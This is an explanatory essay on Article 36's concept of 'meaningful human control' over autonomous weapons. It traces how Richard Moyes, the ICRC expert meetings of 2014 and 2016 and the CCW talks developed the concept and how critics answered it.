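# Richard Moyes, Article 36 and the Red Cross expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

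## Who is Richard Moyes, and what did Article 36 mean by "meaningful human control"?

Richard Moyes is a specialist in weapons policy and a co-founder of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent unnecessary or unacceptable harm from weapons. In 2013 Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control it believed people must exercise over every individual attack, however much of the work a machine does. Campaigners and some governments soon took up the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets without human intervention. In March 2016 Moyes presented the idea to government officials and independent experts at a closed meeting in Versoix, Switzerland.

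The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body founded in 1863, hosted the Versoix meeting. The ICRC protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. It had held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2014. The Versoix meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat a remark but not to name the speaker. But *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's report on the meeting, includes a summary of Moyes's talk under his name.

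States held formal talks separately, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In November 2013 its member states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons the following year, a decision Amnesty International welcomed in *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots*. They held expert meetings in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the ICRC intended its own two meetings to contribute to that discussion.

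Thomas Nash and Moyes founded Article 36 in 2011, according to the entry *Article 36* in the UIA's directory of international associations. They named it after a provision of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The provision, reprinted in the ICRC's legal casebook, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This check is usually called the legal review of new weapons. Moyes took an early interest in these reviews. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) argued in the ICRC's journal that civil society should pay attention to them in their own right.

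Moyes campaigned against other weapons before he worked on autonomous ones. According to Article 36's staff page, he is a former director of policy at Landmine Action and a former co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, and he promoted "meaningful human control" as an organising term. He was Article 36's managing partner by April 2013 and still held that post at the Versoix meeting. The 2013 papers that introduced the phrase carry only the organisation's name, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording is his.

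### The rules on attacks, and the weapons in question

IHL's main rules on fighting apply to "attacks" and are addressed to the people who plan and decide on them. Distinction requires these people to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct force only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them, among other things, to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

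Article 36 illustrated the problem with a sensor-fused shell in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum it wrote for CCW delegates in November 2013. A commander chooses an area and launches the shell over it. The shell's sensors then search for anything that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. A school bus also has a warm engine, so the shell could hit a civilian object when the commander meant to hit a tank. If the bus is next to a tank, somebody has to weigh the passengers against the tank's military value, which a heat sensor cannot do. And if the bus drives into the area just after launch, the commander can no longer control what the shell strikes.

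After its first meeting, the ICRC (2014) noted that states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. For the Versoix meeting, it supplied a working definition that covered any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions". These are selecting targets (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them (using force against them, or neutralising, damaging or destroying them). A weapon qualifies if it can do both without human intervention. Autonomous navigation does not count, so the definition excludes a drone that flies itself but needs a person to choose the target.

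The definition covers the Phalanx, an American 20 mm gun that defends ships. Guns of this type detect an incoming missile by radar, estimate its path and open fire. Once the crew has activated them, they need no further human decision, though the crew supervises and may be able to switch the gun off. The definition also covers the sensor-fused shell. The ICRC stressed that it was not proposing to prohibit everything the definition covered. It wanted to discuss existing weapons, including ones that raise no particular legal problem, to examine how armed forces keep them under control. The ICRC had already called the scope of its own discussions deliberately broad in *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to the first CCW expert meeting.

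### From a ban to a duty

Article 36 entered the debate by calling for a prohibition, without using the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2012, Bolton, Nash and Moyes argued in *Ban autonomous armed robots* by analogy with landmines. A mine responds to the pressure of a foot, and an armed robot would respond to a shape on an infrared sensor. They objected to the automatic violent response to a signal in both cases. They wanted a red line at "fully autonomous targeting" that would cover everything from simple anti-vehicle mines, which no treaty had banned, to the most complex systems in development. They accepted that missile defence might need to be considered separately.

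Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the organisation as the first NGO to demand such a ban, but acknowledges a debt to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which scientists and scholars had set up in 2009. In the same piece, Article 36 warned that opponents of these weapons might be unwise to rest their case on claims about what robots will never be able to do, since such claims can go out of date. This tactical advice helps to explain what Article 36 did next.

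Article 36's *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper on British policy, still includes the ban but now bases it on a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Someone defending only a ban has to say which machines are too autonomous, while someone defending the obligation can start from what a person must know and do when using force, and then rule out any weapon that makes that impossible.

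Article 36 was responding to a gap between two British government statements. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, had assured Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports back to a human supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system could properly assess the legal principles. Article 36 replied that both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Some human will always set some parameters of a mission, and the organisation did not think that was enough.

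It made the same point more bluntly in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the press release that went out with the paper. It argued that a person who orders a system into the field does not have meaningful control if the system then selects and attacks individual targets on its own. Moyes said in the release that it "doesn't seem a lot to ask" for the government to commit to such control over individual attacks.

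What would be enough? The April paper sets out these requirements and leaves open whether there are more:

1. Information. The operator and the others who plan an attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why any particular object has come up as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have in that place.
2. Action. A human operator has to take a positive step to initiate the attack.
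3. Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for its outcome.

Moyes brought a fuller list to Versoix three years later. In 2013 the more demanding part was arguably that the list applied to each individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects. But it held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks, each of which needs its own timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects. The paper does not define where one attack ends and the next begins, so a state could count a week-long patrol as a single attack and claim to meet the requirements with one briefing and one order.

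The list reflects Article 36's view that applying the law requires moral judgement. The Ministry of Defence had written that distinction and proportionality would be hard for a machine to "solve". Article 36 thought these rules had no solution in that sense. Nobody can state the point at which expected civilian deaths become excessive; a commander has to make a moral judgement, others dispute it, and the law develops through such disputes. Article 36 also argued that compliance has value only where the agent was free to do otherwise, and that hardly anyone would want to field a machine that was free to choose war crimes. If these arguments are right, better software would not remove the objection.

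The argument shows that a human must make the judgement, but not when. A defender of autonomous weapons can agree that proportionality requires moral judgement and reply that the commander exercises it in choosing the weapon, place and time. Article 36 itself partly accepted this reasoning. It noted that ship-mounted anti-missile guns and sensor-fused munitions already make the final choice of target, and that the case for their lawful use rests on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long the weapons operate. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be.

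Ministers had said that existing IHL was sufficient and that they had no plans to call for an international ban. In the paper, Article 36 argues that a treaty was needed however Britain read existing law. If Britain thought the law already excluded fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and support an instrument that made the exclusion explicit. If Britain thought the law did not exclude them, yet promised never to build them, the law had a gap that a new rule should fill. The government could reply that it wanted to keep its policy and its legal obligations separate, though that would weaken the word "always" in Lord Astor's promise.

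### The fire button

Article 36 published the April paper as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it had co-founded with other non-governmental organisations. In June 2013 Maya Brehm of Article 36 briefed the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisers on the coalition's behalf and called for a pre-emptive ban (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). By November the organisation was addressing the CCW's member states. In its memorandum to them, it began the discussion of human control by saying that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back to anyone.

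Everybody therefore accepts some human control, but the memorandum uses an example to show how little that settles. A person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Military writers would call this person "in the loop", since the weapon does not fire without them, but an automatic connection between the light and the weapon would do the same job. The case meets the April requirement for action and completely fails the one for information. It also does badly on accountability, because the person could be punished afterwards but had no means of knowing what they were firing at.

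This led Article 36 to ask at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. It set no threshold, but it identified factors that move a weapon towards that point, using the sensor-fused shell as its example. One is the "proxy indicator", the measurable feature (heat, shape, perhaps biometric data) that stands in for "legitimate target". A looser indicator matches more tractors and buses, and even an object that matches perfectly may be a lawful target today and a civilian object tomorrow. The other factors are the size of the area in which the weapon acts alone and how long it does so. When the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there and to apply the law to it. Article 36 feared that claims of ever better sensors would be used to justify gradually larger areas and longer times.

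It therefore asked states to begin by explaining how they controlled the weapons they already had. This was a shrewd way to get facts out of governments, but it carries a risk. Once accepted weapons become the standard, any definition of meaningful control that they don't meet looks too strict. This problem arose within months, when the analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons failed one set of minimum standards for meaningful control that speakers had put forward at the CCW in May 2014.

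### How new was the wording?

Scharre's remark appears in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper on the phrase by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR found that both sides of the debate had already talked about "human control" over weapons. In 2010, experts convened by ICRAC in Berlin warned of "the loss of human control" over the use of lethal force. The US Department of Defense used the words in its November 2012 directive on autonomy, which also required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR also mentions the ICRC, but the ICRC documents it cites date from May 2014, a year after Article 36's paper, so they don't show an earlier use.

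UNIDIR credits Article 36 with the full phrase "meaningful human control". UNIDIR was itself involved in the discussion, having convened a meeting on the subject in May 2014. Moyes took part, as did Neil Davison, an adviser in the ICRC's arms unit. The ICRC also credits Article 36 in its Versoix report, citing a briefing paper of May 2014, although the phrase was by then more than a year old.

UNIDIR thought the word "meaningful" was useful because it draws attention to the quality of what the human does, whereas "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only the human's position. The word is also subjective, and UNIDIR expected some to argue that good design and reliable, predictable functioning were enough for meaningful control, even if no person approved each attack. UNIDIR doubted that this subjectivity ruled the phrase out as a basis for law, because treaties already rely on terms such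 as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

Article 36 was more concerned that, by 2014, people were repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", which it had always included. Without them, some might mean control over the weapon system and others control over its critical functions. Under the first reading, a defence ministry that tests a weapon thoroughly and sets strict rules for its use can claim to control the system, even if nobody looks at any particular attack before it happens.

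## What happened to the idea at the Geneva meeting of March 2014?

In late March 2014, about a year after Article 36 published its paper on "meaningful human control", the ICRC held a three-day meeting on autonomous weapons at the Château de Penthes in Geneva. It was attended by 13 individual experts and by officials and officers from 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and the United Kingdom. Neither Richard Moyes nor anyone else from Article 36 is on the participant list in the ICRC's report.

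The campaigners at the meeting were Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and two members of ICRAC, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, who was ICRAC's vice-chair. ICRAC and Article 36 had members in common. A later ICRAC membership list includes Moyes, Thomas Nash and Matthew Bolton, who together wrote Article 36's 2012 call for a ban, but it does not give the dates they joined.

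The sessions covered civilian and military robotics, weapons in use and in development, military usefulness, national policies, IHL, accountability and, on the last morning, ethics. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, so the summary the ICRC published on 9 May attributes remarks only to "a speaker" or "a participant". The full report followed in November with chapters by eight of the speakers and the ICRC's background paper, so readers can see who used Article 36's phrase and whether they credited it.

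### Agreement on control, but not on "meaningful"

According to the ICRC's summary, participants recognised the importance of keeping human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what would make that control "meaningful". The ICRC cautioned that its highlights did not necessarily mean that participants agreed. It did note broad agreement, in the session on national policies, that humans must retain control over the use of force. Several participants in that session complained that nobody had explained what "appropriate" or "meaningful" control would be for a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets.

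One speaker thought armed forces would want supervised weapons anyway, because they need systematic control over the use of force. A participant asked how meaningful supervision could be if the supervisor had only a very short time to step in. The ICRC's background paper described how an American Patriot air defence system in Iraq shot down two friendly jets in 2003 after mistaking them for incoming missiles. Military researchers partly blamed "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine too much. The Patriot would still have passed a test that required only a human "on the loop", because its crew could override it.

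People also disagreed about whether existing IHL was sufficient. Some thought it was, perhaps with more guidance on testing and legal reviews. Others wanted an explicit ban, or a new legal norm that would require and define meaningful human control. In the ethics session, one speaker argued for such a norm because IHL and human rights law already require human control, partly by implication. The speaker was probably Asaro, since the only other invited speaker in that session, Peter Lee, does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in his chapter.

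### Who used the phrase, and who cited Article 36

Only Sharkey credited Article 36 with the idea. In his chapter of the ICRC report he wrote that humans need to exercise "meaningful control" over weapons, with a footnote to the memorandum that Article 36 had written for CCW delegates in November 2013. He then tried to make the idea more precise by ranking weapons according to what the human does:

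1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey accepted the first two levels if the human gives the decision adequate consideration, and thought level 3 could be acceptable with enough time to deliberate. He rejected levels 4 and 5 as too risky. But a ship's Phalanx gun, which fires on incoming missiles unless somebody stops it, seems to belong at level 4. Sharkey said in a footnote that such weapons may be acceptable against military objects because they work from a fixed base, in uncluttered surroundings and under constant human monitoring. If that is right, the human involvement a weapon needs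 also depends on where it operates and what it can hit, which his ranking leaves out.

Asaro used the phrase repeatedly without citing Article 36, and included it in his definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that selects targets and directs violent force against them without meaningful human control. The ICRC's working definition required only that the weapon could select and attack targets independently. Asaro favoured a ban. A ban based on the ICRC's definition would cover Phalanx, while one based on his would exempt any weapon under meaningful human control, so the dispute would shift to what "meaningful" means.

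Asaro's argument for control started from the precautions that Additional Protocol I requires of commanders. He took these to imply that before each attack a person must reason morally about the possible harm to civilians and weigh it against military necessity, which he thought no algorithm could do. He also compared "meaningful human control" with "superfluous injury", a term the drafters of IHL developed to express an existing feeling that some wounds were cruel and militarily pointless. He hoped the new phrase could do the same for the feeling that machines should not decide to kill.

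Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, came closest to Article 36's proposal. He argued that accountability depends on control. A commander whose weapon does something unforeseeable can plausibly blame the machine, and if programmers, manufacturers and officers share responsibility, nobody may end up being held responsible. He concluded that states should have a positive duty to ensure meaningful human control over "each attack or use of force". Article 36 had also called for a positive obligation covering every individual attack. Heyns did not cite Article 36, but his chapter has no footnotes and Asaro's only footnote is to one of his own articles, so the missing citations are little evidence of where they got the phrase "meaningful human control".

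Three members of the ICRC's legal division drafted the background paper and took its account of human control from that article by Asaro. He had written that having a human in the decision process is necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. The drafters added that, "in other words", the process should allow meaningful human control. Article 36's list from April 2013 also included information and accountability, but the drafters did not cite the organisation and used "Article 36" to mean the treaty provision. The published paper is an edited version of the one participants received before the meeting, so the phrase "meaningful human control" may not have been in the original.

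### Two experts who were not persuaded

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, agreed with the campaigners that IHL addresses only human beings. But he argued in his chapter of the ICRC report that the people who plan an attack can be far from it in time and place, as long as they set the machine's parameters, make sure it follows them and give it the information it needs. He also denied that the rules on targeting call for subjective value judgements. He would have welcomed an agreed formula for proportionality, for soldiers as well as machines, whereas Article 36 held that proportionality has no such solution.

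Even so, Sassòli saw a serious obstacle to letting a weapon operate unattended for long. The military advantage of destroying a target changes with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting, so a machine would need constant updates to apply proportionality, except where the risk to civilians was clearly negligible. So someone can reject Article 36's moral argument and still have a good reason to limit how long a weapon operates unattended.

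Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, opposed the proposed ban as premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. In a footnote, he mentioned Article 36 as one of the groups that wanted an outright ban.

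### "Appropriate judgment" and "always under human control"

Only the United States and the United Kingdom were known to have national policies on autonomous weapons, and both presented them at the meeting. Paul Scharre, the analyst who soon afterwards questioned the proposed standards for meaningful control, gave the American presentation. The American directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires. According to the ICRC's summary of the session, the right level could vary with the weapon, the operating environment and the type of force.

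The directive is more specific about which weapons need extra approval. It accepts the use of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a human has selected, for lethal attack and defence. Supervised autonomous weapons may defend a ship or base against vehicles, missiles and other objects. Unsupervised ones may do some non-lethal jobs, such as jamming electronic equipment. Lethal systems that go beyond these limits can still be approved, but they need special review before development and again before use. "Judgment" is also a weaker requirement than control, since a commander can exercise good judgment in launching a weapon and have no influence over it afterwards.

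The British speakers repeated that the operation of weapons would always be under human control, and that Britain would not permit the "autonomous release of weapons". But Britain defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon could do. It called existing systems "automated", and the speakers said that human control over those could consist of a human setting the programmed parameters within which the weapon operates. Article 36 had complained about this reading a year earlier. The British answer helps explain why so many people at the meeting could agree on human control.

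### Limits on area and time

The discussion of existing weapons produced something more concrete. According to the ICRC's summary, participants identified these influences on how much autonomy armed forces consider acceptable:

- the task, such as attack or defence
- the target, whether objects or people
- the type of force, for example electronic jamming or physical force
- the setting, whether simple or cluttered
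- how easy it is to tell targets apart in that setting
- how humans interact with the weapon and oversee it
- the weapon's freedom to move, including whether it is fixed or mobile and how wide an area it covers
- the time frame, from a single moment to a long period
- how predictable and reliable the weapon is, and so how far people trust it

Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 had identified area and time as central to human control. The ICRC's experts discussed both limits in March 2014, two years before Moyes addressed them at Versoix. The participants described military practice but did not propose a rule. They also did not say how to combine the factors, for instance whether a very reliable weapon could be allowed to operate over a wider area.

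The ICRC's background paper gave a legal reason for the limit on time. William Boothby, another of the experts in Geneva, had argued that planners can assess proportionality in advance if their assumptions stay reliable for as long as the weapon is deployed. The paper described this as most likely in a static, predictable place and doubtful in a changing one. It also cited the lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who was not at the meeting. He had written that the longer the gap between the last human input and the strike, the greater the risk that the battlefield will have changed, and the less reasonable the decision to deploy the weapon.

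### Six questions for states

The CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with delegations from 87 countries. On the opening day, the ICRC reported on its March meeting and put six questions to the delegations. It asked what weapons the talks should cover, what "meaningful human control" is, what states could learn from existing weapons, how more autonomy would affect compliance with IHL, whether autonomous weapons are necessary, and whether they are ethically acceptable.

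In its second question, the ICRC asked states to clarify the phrase but did not adopt it as its own standard. It asked whether the required level of control is the same in all circumstances and how states would put the concept into practice. It suggested that they look for answers in their existing weapons and share their legal reviews of those weapons. The fifth question also put some pressure on governments, since a state that can do the same military task by remote control may not need autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

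Article 36 wrote its memorandum, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, before the ICRC spoke, but the memorandum addresses many of the same issues. Article 36 asked states to reaffirm that meaningful human control is necessary, to explain how they control existing weapons and how their national policies define human control, and to support an explicit ban on weapons that operate without such control over individual attacks.

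The memorandum updated the one from November and added a British example, the Brimstone anti-tank missile. Brimstone's radar compares what it detects with a stored target signature, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no match. Users can set it to start searching only at a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a set box. In Afghanistan this was not enough, because the rules of engagement required a person to monitor the missile until impact, so Brimstone acquired more mechanisms for human oversight. As one answer to the ICRC's question about circumstances, the example suggests that the same weapon can need closer control in a more complicated war.

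Article 36 also tied its insistence on "individual attacks" to the legal judgement commanders must make about each one. It now acknowledged that states would need to discuss where one attack ends and another begins, a gap in its 2013 proposal, but it suggested no boundary. It was more flexible on wording, and accepted that terms such as "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement referred to "the same or similar concepts". This made it easier for the United States to join the discussion, but risked letting the US claim that its directive already met the standard.

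Two members of the organisation argued the case at the meeting. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, hoped that states would agree in November on a mandate for formal work and eventually negotiate a treaty establishing the positive obligation that Article 36 had proposed in 2013. The March summary had mentioned a ban and a norm on human control as alternatives, whereas Article 36 held that the ban followed from the norm.

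Some governments hoped to rely on legal reviews to keep unlawful weapons out of service. Thomas Nash (2014) replied in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that reviewers would first need a common understanding of what meaningful human control is in practice. He also warned delegates against talking as if a weapon could decide whether an attack was legal. He thought a human must always decide that, and that the principles of humanity behind IHL require people to reason morally about individual attacks.

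Several governments were receptive. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as having spoken strongly for human control over individual attacks. Sharkey and Heyns, who had both used the idea at the ICRC's meeting, raised it again at the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, another campaigners' account, describes meaningful human control as the main point of common ground. The chair's draft report was more reserved, noting that many speakers had stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", while other delegations wanted further study. Some states endorsed a ban, but most wanted to keep talking before choosing a course.

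## What did Moyes argue at Versoix in March 2016, and does the argument hold?

The ICRC held its second meeting at a hotel in Versoix, just outside Geneva, on 15 and 16 March 2016. Officials from 20 states came, along with 14 individual experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics. On the second afternoon Moyes opened the session on human control. Merel Ekelhof, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam who attended with the Dutch delegation, spoke after him, followed by Peter Asaro, who had also spoken in 2014.

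Moyes's chapter in the ICRC's report is a written summary, and the ICRC warns that some of these summaries go beyond what the speakers presented. Most of the text also appears in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper by Moyes that Article 36 issued for the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. The chapter is therefore good evidence of what Moyes thought that year but weaker evidence of what he said at Versoix, though the ICRC's own account of the session confirms the outline.

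### From the people the law binds to the attack

Moyes's legal argument rests on the premise that only people can apply the law. He quoted Marco Sassòli in support, who had said at the 2014 meeting that only human beings are addressees of IHL. Like Thomas Nash two years earlier, Moyes objected to describing weapons as following the law. When a munition fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, it is carrying out a process, and the commander who expects that process to hit only tanks is the one applying the rule of distinction, well or badly.

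What does the commander have to judge? Moyes took his answer from three articles of Additional Protocol I:

- Under article 51, an attack must be proportionate and directed at a specific military objective.
- Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
- Under article 57, the duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the objective and choose the means.

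All these duties concern an attack, so Moyes treated the attack as the unit that needs a human legal judgement. He drew two limits from this. A machine may not go from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one and has some way to act on that judgement. It also may not set its own military objective. He stressed that neither limit depends on what future machines will be able to do.

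The step from "the law binds people" to "a person must judge each attack" is open to challenge. A taxpayer who uses software to work out the bill still owes the money. Someone could similarly argue that article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that a commander may use a machine to complete it. Moyes called this an abrogation of human agency, but he asserted this more than he argued for it. The requirement to judge the advantage at the time supports him better, because a program written months earlier can't contain the commander's current plans. But this shows only that the machine needs fresh information from people, not that a person must make a fresh judgement.

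### How an attack could grow

Article 36 had accepted since 2013 that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. Moyes therefore needed a further premise, that an attack has some boundary in space, time or concept. He explained this premise using the levels at which armed forces plan: tactical (the local fighting), operational and strategic. If commanders made legal judgements only at the strategic level, they could approve a large operation as lawful overall even though some actions within it were violations. So he held that people must also make legal judgements at the most local level.

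Moyes worried most that autonomy would lead commanders to make this judgement at a more general level. An army whose weapon can hunt for targets over a wide area for hours has a reason to count everything the weapon does in that time as one attack. Its commanders would still make a legal assessment, but of a broad expected outcome, and they would know much less about the risk to particular civilians. The judgement the treaty requires could become almost meaningless without any change to the treaty's text.

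Moyes develops the point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), written for the April CCW meeting with Heather Roff, a political scientist who had presented data on existing missiles at Versoix. They argue that orders from the operational or strategic level can't count as control over attacks, and that states should use a requirement for human control to resist any widening of the concept of an attack. They also concede that nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms.

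Moyes gave no example of a state stretching the concept in this way. His argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it is plausible because states would gain military freedom from a broad reading and there is no agreed definition to rule one out.

### What control requires

Article 36's 2013 list covered information, a positive human action and accountability. In his ICRC chapter Moyes added requirements for the technology itself and for intervention after launch:

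1. Technology. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, should fail without causing outcomes that people need to avoid, and should be transparent enough for ordinary users to understand.
2. Information. The commander needs to know the intended outcome, what the weapon will treat as a target, how it will apply force, and what else is in the area.
3. Timely judgement and intervention. A person decides to activate the weapon while the information is still good, and somebody can stop a weapon that operates for longer.
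4. Accountability. This covers the commander and also the wider organisation that produced the weapon and supplied the information.

Moyes thought predictability depended mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings. He therefore turned Article 36's earlier point about area and time into a rule of thumb that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer time means less control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land. Time also matters because the commander's intentions may change after launch.

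He was less settled on intervention. In the April paper he wrote that some capacity to intervene "may be" necessary for longer operations, but in the ICRC chapter he wrote that a clear capacity "will be" necessary. He did not say how long an operation could run without it. Roff and Moyes also allowed the intervention to come from another system or process, which is surprisingly permissive for a paper on human control.

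Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had proposed testing any such list against weapons that states already used without controversy, because they thought states were unlikely to adopt a definition that ruled those weapons out. At least 30 countries, for instance, had defensive systems that fire on incoming threats under human supervision.

One of these is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and it does well on Moyes's list. A speaker at Versoix said that the commander activates it for limited periods, watches it and can switch it off, and that its computer receives constant updates on civilian flights.

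The Mark 60 CAPTOR is a mine tethered to the seabed that launches a torpedo when it recognises a submarine. Another speaker said that nobody can communicate with such mines once they are in place, and that some sea mines stay active for as long as their batteries last. If long operation requires a clear capacity to intervene, these weapons fail the requirement. Moyes might have accepted that result, since in 2012 he had wanted a ban that covered even simple anti-vehicle mines, but navies that own sea mines probably would not.

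### The word and the definition

Critics often complained that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" were equally vague until states agreed what control had to include. He preferred "meaningful" because it states a general principle, whereas "appropriate" suggests a different answer for each context. He also liked that it suggests human meaning rather than administrative procedure. He suspected that some officials disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" because no state had invented it.

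This is a reasonable defence of an unfinished term, and Moyes did present the term as unfinished. He described it as a way to structure a debate, not as the debate's conclusion. Roff later recalled in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" meant to get states to the negotiating table.

One participant at Versoix preferred plain "human control", arguing that control is either present or absent. A person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on seems to be a counterexample, but the participant could reply that this person has no control at all. In that case the word "control" already implies a threshold, and somebody still has to say where it lies. Moyes would lose little by dropping "meaningful", since Roff and Moyes often use "human control" to mean the same thing as "meaningful human control".

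Moyes also proposed that the CCW define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that have elements of autonomy and operate without the necessary human control. The ICRC's working definition covered both acceptable and unacceptable weapons, whereas his covers only unacceptable ones. With his definition, states could stop arguing about degrees of autonomy, but they would have to agree on what human control is necessary.

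Moyes said that a weapon could fall into the category through its design or through the way people use it. The same munition might be acceptable when used for ten minutes over empty desert but not for a day over a town. An inspector could not always tell from the weapon alone whether it fell into the category, so a treaty using this definition would have to regulate use as well as possession.

### A group of vehicles

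Moyes illustrated the problem with a weapon that strikes individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. If the commander knows that the vehicles are all in one bounded area, and knows that area, a single legal judgement can reasonably cover all the strikes, because the group is the objective and the commander can estimate who else is nearby.

If the vehicles spread out, each may still be a lawful target, but the commander knows less and less about what surrounds it. Destroying a vehicle far from the fighting may also bring less military advantage. At some point it becomes unreasonable to make one judgement for the whole group, and Moyes admitted that the law alone does not determine where that point is.

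Two loitering munitions (weapons that fly over an area looking for targets) in the ICRC's report show how large the search area could be. The Hero 30, designed for use against people, has a range of 40 km and flies for 30 minutes. The TARES, designed for use against equipment, has a range of 200 km and flies for 4 hours. Moyes did not make this calculation himself, but if each could search the full circle within its range, the Hero 30 would cover about 5,000 square kilometres and the TARES about 126,000, roughly three times the area of Switzerland. A commander could set much tighter limits, and in 2016 a human chose the targets for both weapons. But if software took over that choice and the limits stayed this wide, a commander using the TARES would have to know what was in the whole area and how it might change over four hours.

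Area and time also leave out how hard a target is to recognise. The smaller weapon in the comparison targets people, and combatants may be much harder for a sensor to recognise than military vehicles. Moyes restricted his rule of thumb to environments of equal complexity and gave no method for weighing a harder target against a smaller area.

### Control through planning

Ekelhof thought the debate paid too little attention to what happens before a weapon is launched. She described NATO's targeting process in six phases. The commander sets objectives, and staff then develop and validate targets, analyse the available weapons, and match weapons to targets. The assigned unit repeats these steps in more tactical detail and carries out the attack. Finally, staff assess the result.

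Her example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches a predefined area for hostile radar signals and attacks their source. Nobody can intervene in its choice of target after activation, but she argued that people can remain in control of it because they have chosen the goal, the weapon, the area and the conditions of use.

This is closer to Moyes's view than it seems. He accepted that much of a commander's information comes from a wider system, but he thought someone had to use it at some point to make an informed judgement about the attack. The tactical planning in NATO's fifth phase is a natural place for that judgement. Ekelhof also counted limits on area and time as a form of control.

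Moyes and Ekelhof differ over a case in which the planning was thorough but nobody could say where or when the weapon would strike. Ekelhof did not say how much planning makes up for that uncertainty, though she warned that machines might come to dominate the targeting process. She was more critical in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where she complained that nobody knew what "meaningful human control" meant in practice and concluded that the phrase was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

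Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College argued at Versoix for a different standard, under which people keep control as long as they can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL, even if no human makes a decision shortly before the strike. A weapon that reliably found enemy tanks across a whole province might meet that standard. Moyes would still ask what was next to each tank and what destroying it would achieve that day.

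Schuller could reply that a commander who doesn't know these things can't predict compliance with proportionality either. If so, the two standards would give similar results in places full of civilians. They would differ in empty desert or open sea, where Schuller could allow a weapon to search a wide area for a long time and Moyes would want a new judgement for each attack.

### Are existing law and legal reviews enough?

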